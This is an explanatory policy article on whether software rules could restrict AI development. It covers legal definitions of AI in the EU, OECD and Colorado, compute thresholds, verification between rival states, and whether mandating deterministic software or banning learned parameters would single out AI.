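# Can software rules restrict AI development? Definitions, code checks, compute limits and verification

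## What would it mean to restrict AI through software?

Governments that want to slow or stop AI development can regulate companies, data centres, chips or software. A software rule could restrict what code people may write or run, require programs to give identical results every time, limit how much computation they may use, or require their makers to prove certain things about them beforehand. Such rules are appealing because every AI system is a program, and people can read programs, test them and sometimes prove theorems about them. But a rule against AI development has to leave other programs alone, such as spreadsheets and weather models.

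### Programs, weights and training

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. Programmers write it as source code, which is text in a language such as C++. A program called a compiler then translates that text into a binary, the coded instructions that the processor carries out. A trained person can read source code, though slowly. Binaries are much harder to read because the translation discards the comments, most of the names and much of the visible structure.

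Current AI systems also have weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A large language model has many billions of them, stored in a file as data. The program that uses them can be short, a few hundred lines for a simple language model, and almost everything interesting about the system depends on the weights. The same program can write working software or produce gibberish depending on which weights it loads, so someone who reads only the code can't tell which it will do.

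Developers get the weights by training, which repeats a cycle of three steps. Suppose a model has a single weight w, currently 2, and multiplies its input by w. For the input 3, the right answer is 9. In the forward pass, the program computes the output, 2 × 3 = 6, which is 3 too low. In the backward pass, it calculates how the error would change if w changed slightly. The slope of the squared error (3w − 9)² is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so raising w reduces the error. The optimiser update then moves w a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.01, w becomes 2 + 0.01 × 18 = 2.18, and the output rises to 6.54. A large training run does this to billions of weights at once, over trillions of fragments of text.

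Inference is the forward pass alone, with the weights held fixed, as when a chatbot answers a customer's question. Reinforcement learning combines inference with weight updates. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and an update shifts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is therefore inference, which matters when trying to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers.

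Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. As a rule of thumb, a standard language model needs about two FLOP per weight for each text fragment in the forward pass and about four more in the backward pass. Training a model of 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes around 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An ordinary processor would take too long to do this, so developers use accelerators, chips that do thousands of such operations in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which chip makers first designed to draw pictures on screens.

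### One multiplication, three uses

That ancestry exists because most of the arithmetic in both cases is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, the program pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the corresponding entries and adds up the products.

A graphics engine rotates a scene by multiplying the coordinates of every corner of every object by a small table that encodes the rotation. Some of the leading global weather models describe the atmosphere partly as a sum of smooth waves, and they multiply by large fixed tables to convert between the waves and a grid of points on the map. In a language model, each layer multiplies a table of numbers that represents the text so far by a table of weights. All three programs can call the same library routine on the same chip. The programs differ in what the numbers stand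 for and what people do with the result, neither of which is part of the multiplication.

One might hope that training at least leaves a trace of its own, because of the backward pass. In matrix form, if the forward pass computes Y = XW, the backward pass computes XᵀG and GWᵀ, where G holds the slopes of the error with respect to Y and the raised T means a table with its rows and columns swapped. So the backward pass is two more matrix multiplications. Nor is working backwards to find slopes peculiar to AI. Several national weather services do it every day. To find the state of the atmosphere that best fits the latest observations, they carry the mismatch backwards through the equations of the forecast and correct the starting state accordingly. Put "weights" where that sentence has "starting state" and it describes training reasonably well. (Some forecasters now also run neural networks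 that they have trained on past weather, so even the label "weather model" straddles the line.)

In practice, training runs for large language models tend to use bigger tables, coarser number formats and many more chips for much longer. A regulator can use these differences, but they reflect how developers currently work, and a developer with a reason to change them can try.

### Where a rule can attach

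A rule might restrict the text of the code, for example by banning certain routines or libraries. An inspector can then check a program by reading it, without running it. The weakness of this approach is that two programs with quite different texts can compute the same thing, and the text doesn't include the model's weights.

A rule might instead restrict how a program behaves when it runs. One such proposal would require software to be deterministic, meaning the same input and starting state always give the same output. Other rules would forbid a program from learning from data or from doing some specified dangerous thing. These rules concern what computer scientists call semantic properties, which are properties of what a program computes rather than of how its text looks.

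A third possibility is to limit how much computation a program uses, whatever the program does. Legislators already do this with compute thresholds, which are numbers of operations above which duties apply. The last possibility is prior approval, where a computer may run only programs that some authority has cleared. The authority might first require formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets a stated specification. Under prior approval, the regulator doesn't have to search for AI among all the world's programs, but everyone who wants to run a new program has to ask first.

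### Three tests

Whichever of these a government chooses, the rule has to pass the same three tests.

1. Does it separate AI development from ordinary computing?
2. Can anyone check compliance?
3. Does it survive someone who wants to break it?

A rule meant to separate AI development from other software can err by missing AI development or by flagging programs that have nothing to do with AI. Because there are so many unrelated programs, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that an inspector examines a million programs, 100 of which train AI models, using a method that misclassifies 1% of each group. The method would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag 9,999 unrelated programs, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

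The line can be hard to draw even inside an AI company. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considered a rule requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety research. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* concludes that a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, since most research is probably some of both. Its preferred solution is to make companies publish the results and nearly all of the code from that share, so that any firm using that computing to get ahead would hand its gains to competitors. This suggests that a rule that fails the separation test may still work if it can be redesigned so that the distinction matters less.

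Checking compliance means establishing what happened on somebody else's machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into confirming that declared uses of computing power were what the developer claimed, and confirming that there were no undeclared uses. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, current techniques cannot reliably verify a leading model's inner workings to an outside party, but the amount of computing power and its split between training and inference can be checked now or will be soon. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a state could verify perfectly that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, it would still have to ask whether that number had anything to do with the danger.

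The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project describes illustrates the problem of survival. Companies must spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers, which leaves none for training. A company could comply while an outside firm used its models to generate training data and sent back the graded results for use after the pause. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, but those promises need checking too.

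### A regulator at home and a rival abroad

How hard these tests are depends on who is checking whom. A domestic regulator can use the law to demand documents, place auditors inside a company, protect whistleblowers and punish lies. The AI Futures Project thinks that embedded auditors backed by the government should be enough within a country, and that the United States could order its companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation.

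Rival states have none of those powers over one another, and each suspects that the other will cheat. A state might also do what a company rarely would, such as open up its own chips or interfere with them before they reach the data centre. It may also have covert compute, which is hardware that the other side does not know exists. The AI Futures Project expects that, without preparation, an international pause might require each country to switch off the large majority of its GPUs for a time, because nobody could verify a milder restriction quickly enough.

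Software-only controls also differ from controls anchored in hardware. If a regulator orders a company to install a monitoring program, the company still owns the machine, so it can alter the program, feed it false readings, or run it as required on one machine while training on another. A hardware anchor is a component the owner cannot change through software alone. It could be a secret key inside the chip that signs a statement about which software is running (an attestation), or a separate device that taps the cables between chips.

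The boundary between software and hardware restrictions is blurry. The AI Futures Project counts attestations from trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor) among its "software-only" tools, reasoning that a company could hardly defeat them without physically tampering with its own data centre. However, an attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, and Baker and colleagues classify the same family of features as hardware. The distinction may hardly matter against a company, but it matters a great deal against a state that is willing to take chips apart.

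Software is also easier to copy than hardware. A brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives this as a reason to prefer computing power as the point of control: people can duplicate and share algorithms and data at almost no cost, while chips are physical objects that a government can count, withhold or watch. Even so, the brief reports no consensus that hardware checks between states are feasible. Expert estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, but they consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and they expect that people will be able to circumvent the technical checks until research on them has made substantial progress.

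### The 2026 calls for pacing tools

The question became practical in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 initial signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, the signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, not for a pause.

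Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour developing verification technology for parties that distrust each other, but they doubt whether a slowdown would do more good than harm. Politicians disagree more sharply. By September, China was calling the push for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the British prime minister wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI in November 2027, and that Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

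*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is the most specific proposal so far from the head of an AI company. It outlines five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build better AI models). A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei's company, Anthropic, adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

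The AI Futures Project thinks the idea is promising but the numbers are too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay it by about two weeks. These estimates are medians from the group's own forecasting model and have wide uncertainty.

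The rules that Amodei and the AI Futures Project recommend depend on computing power, measured capability, assessed risk or what a company uses its models for, not on what a program's text contains. These rules still require a definition of AI research. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, and that at the extreme a model might one day build its successor with no human involved. He wants a principled line somewhere between the two. To enforce a waiting period, an auditor would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project says this "seems doable with some iteration."

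## Can the law say which software counts as AI?

A legislature that wants to restrict AI development has to specify which programs it means. It can define AI by technique (how developers build a program), capability (what the program can do), use (what people do with it) or resources (how much computing power it consumes). Existing legal definitions mix these approaches. Their drafters mostly wanted companies to disclose and document things, and weren't trying to stop anyone from building AI.

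### Four kinds of definition

A definition by technique might cover any program built with machine learning, in which the program finds patterns in data instead of developers writing all the rules. An honest company can apply this definition easily, because its engineers know which methods they used. But technique is a poor guide to danger. Fitting a straight line through ten points is learning from data in the same sense as training a language model, so the drafters must either cover much harmless statistics or write exceptions for it. AI techniques also change over time, and in the 1980s commercial AI largely consisted of handwritten rules.

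Policy documents often define AI by capability instead, as technology that does tasks which ordinarily require human intelligence. Nobody can escape this definition by inventing a new technique, and it is closer to what people worry about. But the tasks it covers change over time. Long division ordinarily required human intelligence until people had calculators. Chatham House, a London policy institute, objected in 2023 that such wording stretches policy to cover technologies that may not exist for years, if ever, though its own examples of what AI couldn't do are now out of date. That breadth is a drawback for ordinary regulation, but a ban on superintelligence is meant to cover technology that doesn't exist yet. The bigger problem for a ban is that nobody can test what a system can do until somebody has built it.

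If the law defines AI by its use, a regulator can cover every program that helps decide who gets a loan, for example, without looking inside the program. Rejected applicants also have a reason to complain. But this kind of definition tends to miss development altogether, because a company can train a powerful model privately without using it to make decisions about anyone.

Resources are the easiest of the four to quantify, and a large language model takes far more computation than any spreadsheet. Legislators therefore sometimes use a compute threshold in place of a definition, even though a count of operations doesn't measure what a model can do or what it is for.

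### The EU's seven elements

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act is probably the most closely studied legal definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break it into seven elements. An AI system:

1. is machine-based;
2. is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy";
3. may adapt after deployment;
4. has objectives, which can be explicit or implicit;
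5. "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs";
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
7. can influence physical or virtual environments through those outputs.

Most of these elements exclude very little software. All software runs on machines. The autonomy element rules out only systems under full manual control, so a program that takes typed input and works out an answer by itself is autonomous enough. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after release can still count. Even a payroll program has an objective and produces output that influences a bank account.

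The remaining element is inference, which the Commission calls an indispensable condition. The Commission takes "infers how to generate outputs" to refer mainly to the building phase, when developers use AI techniques. It recognises two kinds of technique, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which reason from facts and rules that experts have encoded. In practice, then, Article 3(1) defines AI largely by the techniques used to build it, although it seems to describe what a system does.

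Suppose a chess program values a bishop at 3.25 pawns. If the programmer chose that number by judgement, the program is a classical heuristic, which the Commission doesn't count as AI because it doesn't learn from data. If the programmer got the number by fitting a formula to a million recorded games, that reason for excluding it doesn't apply. The two programs could be identical down to the last bit, so an inspector would have to know where the number came from to tell them apart.

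The preamble to the Act makes the definition less clear. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12*, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but the same recital includes logic- and knowledge-based systems, whose rules people also write. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary for companies that have to comply, calls this a contradiction. Pointing out that an expert system chains its rules together to reach conclusions nobody wrote down doesn't easily resolve it, because chess engines and spreadsheets with enough formulas also produce results nobody wrote down.

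### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission published its guidelines in draft in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They exclude four groups of systems:

- systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established methods such as linear and logistic regression (fitting a simple formula to data);
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database, an ordinary spreadsheet or a chart of last month's sales;
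- classical heuristics, with a chess program as the example;
- simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

The Commission's reasons for exclusion differ by group. It concedes that regression models infer, but says they don't go beyond basic data processing, and it treats a method's many years of use as one indication of this. It excludes simple predictors because of their performance, even if they technically rely on machine learning. So a definition based on technique now also depends on a method's age and a system's capability. Age is a weak test, since neural networks date back to the 1950s.

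Weather forecasting shows how hard it is to separate AI from other software. The guidelines exclude physics-based models that use machine learning to approximate cloud processes or turbulence. A forecasting model that is entirely a trained neural network doesn't obviously fit that exception, because it has no physics model to assist. If a weather service replaced its equations with neural networks one at a time, its program would presumably become AI at some point, but the guidelines don't specify when.

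Data Protection Report finds no obvious logic behind the examples and no clear line between "basic" and "advanced" methods. It adds that the regression exclusion matters commercially because insurers and lenders use regression for underwriting and credit scoring, in systems the Act could otherwise treat as high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission says no exhaustive list or automatic determination is possible. That is sensible advice for a lawyer classifying one product, but it rules out any enforcement scheme that needs a machine to apply the definition to millions of programs.

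### The OECD and Colorado

The EU's wording closely follows the revised definition that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, approved in November 2023. The main difference is that the OECD puts autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, which says that systems vary in both. The OECD definition has no exception for rules written by people, and the OECD lists knowledge-based approaches among the techniques the term typically covers. This breadth does little harm because the definition is part of a recommendation, which imposes no fines.

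Colorado's 2024 law regulated "high-risk" AI systems. In May 2026 the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which is due to take effect in January 2027. The new law covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Duties apply when the output materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a home, a loan or medical care.

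This law's coverage depends little on the technique the software uses, though it excludes some tools, including calculators, databases, spam filters and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. It also exempts people who develop such technology solely for research, or for internal purposes without making it available to others for consequential decisions. A company in Denver could train the most capable model in the world and have no duties under this law until someone used it to screen tenants.

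### Eight programs

The table below includes some programs that may be unfamiliar. An alpha-beta chess engine looks ahead through possible moves, skips lines of play that can't change its choice and, in this example, scores positions with a formula that a person wrote. A Kalman filter tracks something, such as an aircraft, by combining a prediction of its position with a noisy measurement. A query optimiser picks the quickest way for a database to answer a question. An expert system applies a long list of if-then rules, for example to diagnose a disease.

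The Commission's guidelines directly address regression, the chess engine, spam filters, language models and expert systems. The EU entries for the other three programs are interpretations of the text, as are most entries in the OECD and capability columns, and a court could disagree with them. The last column uses a hypothetical training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Program | EU AI Act with guidelines | OECD | Colorado | Does tasks that ordinarily need human intelligence | More than 10²⁴ FLOP |
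|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression in a spreadsheet | Out | Probably in | Unclear if it scores people, otherwise out | Arguable | Out |
| Alpha-beta chess engine | Out | Probably in | Out | In | Out |
| Trained spam filter | In | In | Out by name | Arguable | Out |
| Kalman filter | Probably out | Arguable | Out | Probably out | Out |
| Database query optimiser | Probably out | Arguable | Out as part of a database | Arguable | Out |
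| Neural weather model | Probably in | In | Out | In | Out at usual sizes |
| Language model | In | In | Depends on use | In | In if large |
| Hand-written expert system | Unclear | In | Depends on use | In | Out |

No program gets the same clear answer in every column. The query optimiser is my favourite kind of hard case for drafters.

Read literally, the OECD's definition covers a query optimiser, which infers from its input how to generate an output, yet hardly anyone would call it AI. It is unclear whether EU rules count an expert system as AI, because the guidelines list early medical expert systems as AI in one paragraph and mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" in another. Whether Colorado's spreadsheet exclusion covers a regression depends on whether regression is machine learning, and many machine learning textbooks start with it.

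Colorado's law can cover or exclude the same language model, depending on how companies describe it and what uses they allow. The law doesn't cover a chatbot that gives people information if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them.

Someone drafting a ban on advanced AI would want it to cover the language model and exclude most of the other programs. Only the criterion in the resources column does this, but it also excludes smaller language models.

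### Duties and bans

The EU can tolerate a vague definition of AI because meeting the definition creates few duties on its own. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the AI Act. Duties depend on a further question, such as whether a company uses the system to score credit applicants, and Data Protection Report advises companies to start with that question. A general ban on developing AI would have no further question, so the definition alone would determine what was banned.

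A ban also gives companies different incentives than a disclosure rule does. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026). A company that isn't sure whether its customer-service program counts can add a line of text to be safe. If the law banned AI, the cautious choice would be to abandon the product. A company with billions of dollars at stake would instead pay lawyers and engineers to find a version that falls just outside the legal definition. It might describe a large neural network as an aid to an established simulation, or argue that its method has been around for decades. Under a ban, each exception that spares harmless software from a labelling duty would give companies a way to keep developing AI.

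The EU bans some AI practices, including social scoring. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to suppliers who market a system for that purpose or without reasonable safeguards, and to anyone who deploys one for that purpose. An enforcer can recognise these practices without deciding what counts as AI. But the bans cover selling and using systems, so they do little to stop a company from training a model.

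### Can courts work with a vague definition?

Many laws use vague terms. Negligence, for example, depends on "reasonable care", even though no legislature has listed every careless act. The blogger TsviBT therefore asked whether vague definitions are really a problem for a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that an AGI ban needs a precise threshold and severe penalties, for two reasons. First, society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Second, the threat of prison keeps people well away from the line in criminal law, whereas an AGI ban would probably resemble product safety law, where companies can treat fines as a business expense. The lawyer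 compares these companies to multinationals that avoid tax legally and get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent.

The tax example partly supports the other side. Precise rules are often the easiest to avoid because advisers can see exactly what they cover, whereas a company can't be sure it falls just outside a vague standard. Britain has a deliberately general rule against abusive tax arrangements for this reason. The lawyer also expects companies to game compute thresholds, which are about as precise as a rule on AI can be.

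Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, claiming that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reports. The state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement while the court considered the challenge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The legislature then dropped the term, so we don't know whether it would have survived in court, but the lawsuit shows that a well-funded company can delay a vague law. The replacement also relies on a vague phrase, "materially influence", which the attorney general may define further. Companies that misinterpret it will usually have 60 days to correct the mistake. That is reasonable for a disclosure law, but it's hard to see how a company could correct a violation once it has trained a forbidden model and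 may have copied the weights.

Vague terms seem workable for a domestic regulator, whose embedded auditors can tell a company before a project starts whether it is allowed. They are much less promising between rival states, which have no court that both would trust to settle what the terms mean. Severe penalties don't make up for vague terms, because American courts generally require more precision in criminal statutes than in civil ones.

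### Recognising AGI before it exists

Some proposals define AGI by its outcome, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that if a rule depends on a catastrophe happening, it can't be enforced until it is too late. The word "could" arguably makes this a rule about risk instead, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular system carries that risk, and nobody can examine a system that hasn't been built.

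Definitions based on capability run into the same problem a little later. Suppose the law bans any model that can do most office jobs as well as a person. A regulator can't test the model before the training run because its weights don't exist yet. The company can extrapolate from smaller models, but the result is only a forecast, and the company has an incentive to keep it low. After the run, the regulator can test the model, but by then the company has already built what the law forbids. A model that fails the test might also pass later with better tools or more time to work.

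The lawyer would ban precursors instead, and suggests, only as illustrations, the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically. This approach follows nuclear arms control, which uses figures of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The comparison is imperfect. Inspectors use those figures to plan their checks, and a state can legally hold more under safeguards. More importantly, inspectors can weigh plutonium before anyone has made a bomb, but they can't test an AI model for deception until it has been trained.

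A company could still use tests of precursors to decide when to stop before its next model. Amodei's proposed waiting period works roughly like this. But a single training run might produce a model that should never have been built, even if the model before it passed every test. To prevent that run, a regulator needs a rule about something it can check beforehand, such as the planned amount of computation or the code itself.

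## Would requiring deterministic software exclude AI?

One rule about the code itself would require every program to be deterministic, like a calculator that always gives the same answer to the same sum. The rule is appealing because a chatbot can answer the same question in two different ways, but developers can remove almost all of that variation if they have to, and plenty of ordinary software varies too.

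### Four meanings of determinism

A deterministic function, in mathematics, has exactly one output for each input. Squaring is an example, since 7 always gives 49.

Seeded pseudorandom numbers look random but come from a deterministic calculation. For example, a simple generator starts with a number between 0 and 15, called the seed. It multiplies the seed by 5, adds 3, divides by 16 and keeps the remainder, then does the same to each result. The seed 7 gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, and anyone who starts from 7 gets the same sequence. Real generators work on the same principle with much larger numbers and better formulas.

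Bit-for-bit repeatability means that two runs of a program on real machines produce exactly the same ones and zeros. A program that is supposed to compute a deterministic function can still produce different results from run to run, because computers round numbers and don't always do so at the same points in a calculation.

A program is predictable to a human if a person can tell what it will do without running it. Deterministic programs are often not predictable in this sense. For example, a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint, is deterministic, but cryptographers design it so that nobody can guess the fingerprint in advance.

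People who worry about AI mostly want predictability, which a determinism rule doesn't provide. A model that writes a working computer virus is just as dangerous if it writes the same virus every time. Requiring predictability would ban far more than AI, since people mostly run programs to learn things they couldn't have predicted.

### Why a chatbot's answers vary

A neural network with fixed weights is a deterministic function. Its forward pass consists of multiplications, additions and a few fixed formulas, none of which involves chance. The one-weight model described earlier, with w at 2.18, turns 3 into 6.54 every time. A language model has billions more weights, but it also produces the same set of scores each time it is given the same text, with one score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next.

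Randomness comes in after the program computes the scores, when it converts them into probabilities and picks a token at random, a step called sampling. If "Queens" has a probability of 70%, the program might draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose "Queens" when the number is below 0.7. The number normally comes from a pseudorandom generator, so an operator who reuses the seed gets the same numbers again. Operators can also set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the program always take the highest-scoring token.

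At temperature zero the answers ought to be identical, but often they aren't, because of rounding. Most programs store fractions in a format called double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. In exact arithmetic, it makes no difference how someone groups the numbers in a sum. In double precision it does:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0

In the second line, the computer first has to store −10²⁰ + 1. Around 10²⁰, the numbers that double precision can represent are 16,384 apart, so the 1 is lost to rounding. Language models usually store their numbers in much less precise formats, some with only two or three significant digits, and they add up thousands of products at a time.

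Many engineers blamed the GPU's parallelism for changes in the order of additions between runs, but it is mostly not the cause in inference. GPU cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. However, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that a language model's forward pass typically contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. When the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same bits every time.

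The cause was the batch size, the number of users' requests that a server processes together. The server's kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) divide the work differently depending on that number. With many requests, each core can add up a whole list of numbers by itself, but with few, several cores share one list and then combine their subtotals, which changes the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

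Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Presumably the two continuations had almost equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one scored higher. The company then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the company improved one kernel.

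### What determinism costs AI developers

An extra 16 seconds on 26 is a noticeable slowdown, but the team behind SGLang, a popular program for running language models, has since cut the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The slowdown varies, though. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which a single request for a deterministic answer cut the speed of the entire batch by 56%, and *CoRun* (2026) reports one batch-invariant matrix multiplication that took 36 times as long as the standard version. Both papers propose ways to avoid the slow kernels. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed and redoes whatever fails a check. *CoRun* pads batches so that the ordinary kernels always receive inputs of the same shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) also uses the ordinary kernels with a fixed batch shape.

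Software can produce varying results even in a "deterministic" setting. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four such configurations of SGLang and its rival vLLM. They compared the scores bit by bit while varying conditions such as the batch size and whether the server reused earlier work. Three of the four configurations matched every time on a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches on a Gemma model under every kind of variation. The group's own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it runs more slowly than the standard software. Qin and colleagues point out that passing such tests doesn't establish determinism beyond the tested cases. An inspector could therefore rerun a program a thousand times and still miss a violation.

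Training is harder to make repeatable than inference. It uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, but those can be repeated by using the same seed. The backward pass is harder to repeat because many cores add their contributions to the same total, and the fastest method adds them in whatever order they arrive. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing a fixed order in the backward pass of attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, cut its speed by up to 37.9%. Rescheduling the work so that cores spent less time waiting recovered some of the lost speed.

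*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) avoids the waiting by rounding every contribution to a whole number of tiny units before adding it. Whole numbers give the same total in any order, provided the total isn't too big to store. With this method, a training step for a model with a billion weights took within 0.5% of the usual time, and three training runs from scratch ended with identical weights. Those runs covered roughly 30 million tokens, compared with trillions for a commercial model, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

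At least one leading developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, already uses deterministic software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic kernels for both training and inference. The company says it built them "with minimal performance overhead" but doesn't give a figure. Its engineers wanted runs to be repeatable so that faults would be easier to trace. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say deterministic training is increasingly standard in the industry.

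Determinism can even make training work better. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and their rounding differs slightly. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model without correcting for this, its reward collapsed partway through. When the two programs matched bit for bit, training went smoothly, as it also did with a standard statistical correction. So a law requiring determinism would impose some costs on AI companies, but it would mostly demand something that several of them want anyway. (An inspector would benefit too, since repeatable work is easier to check by rerunning it.)

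### Ordinary programs that would break the rule

The rule would cause more trouble for some software unrelated to AI. A program that generates encryption keys has to produce unpredictable output, so it takes its seed from physical noise, such as tiny variations in hardware timing. In 2008, researchers discovered that a programming change in Debian, a version of Linux, had removed nearly all the noise from its key generator. The main thing that still varied was a process number with 32,768 possible values, so an attacker could work out every likely key in advance.

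Many servers aren't repeatable either. Suppose two customers try to buy the last seat on a flight at the same moment, and the airline's server handles their requests on separate threads, which are parts of a program that run in parallel. The customer whose thread reaches the seat first gets it, and a microsecond's delay can change who that is. If the airline replays the same two requests, the other customer may get the seat.

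A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by trying many random cases. An engineer might estimate the chance that a bridge fails by simulating a million combinations of wind and traffic. The estimate changes slightly with a new random seed. Even with the same seed, a simulation that runs on many cores can give a different estimate, because it may add up its results in a different order and round them differently.

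These programs are deterministic if "input" includes everything that affects the result, such as the noise, the timing and the seed, but so is a language model. Thinking Machines Lab notes that an inference server is deterministic if its input is the full set of requests it is processing, and seems nondeterministic only to a user who can't see the other requests. If the law defines "input" as just what the user typed, it bans the key generator and the airline server along with the chatbot, but the chatbot is legal if the definition includes the seed and the other requests.

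The chatbot's operator could comply more easily than the operators of some of the other programs, by storing the seed and fixing the order of the arithmetic. A bank would have to store the seeds of its encryption keys, which thieves could steal and use to recreate the keys. An airline would have to log the exact order in which its threads ran. Requiring determinism would therefore allow AI systems whose developers take some trouble to comply, while obstructing some programs that the rest of the economy needs.

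Regulators do use determinism for a narrower purpose, which is to decide which trained models a factory may use for critical work. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft on drug manufacturing from an international group of medicines inspectors, would prohibit critical uses of models that might give different outputs for identical inputs. It places language models in that category, but this doesn't follow from the definition, since a language model at temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels gives identical outputs. An image classifier with fixed weights can also meet the requirement. This restriction may also change, since EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page about a workshop that the European Medicines Agency scheduled for mid-2026, lists the question of how the final version could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models.

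### Would a ban on learned parameters work better?

A legislature could instead ban programs that contain learned parameters, which are numbers that a computer has fitted to data. This would distinguish AI from other software much better than requiring determinism. Every leading AI system depends on learned parameters, so developers could not make one legal by changing its random seed or kernels. Key generators and airline servers could remain legal because people write their rules by hand.

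However, the rule might also cover the bridge simulation, which contains learned parameters if the engineer estimated the distribution of wind speeds from past measurements. Spam filters and the regressions that insurers use to set premiums contain them too. Even a traditional weather forecast begins by fitting millions of numbers to the latest observations, and lawmakers would have to explain why those numbers don't count. Exempting programs with fewer than, say, a million learned parameters would exclude the insurers' regressions but not the weather forecasts, and it would turn the rule into a limit on size.

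Inspectors couldn't tell by looking at a number whether it was learned or chosen by a person, as with the chess program's bishop. They could assume that billions of weights were learned, because that is too many for a person to have plausibly entered by hand, but for smaller programs they would need the developer's records.

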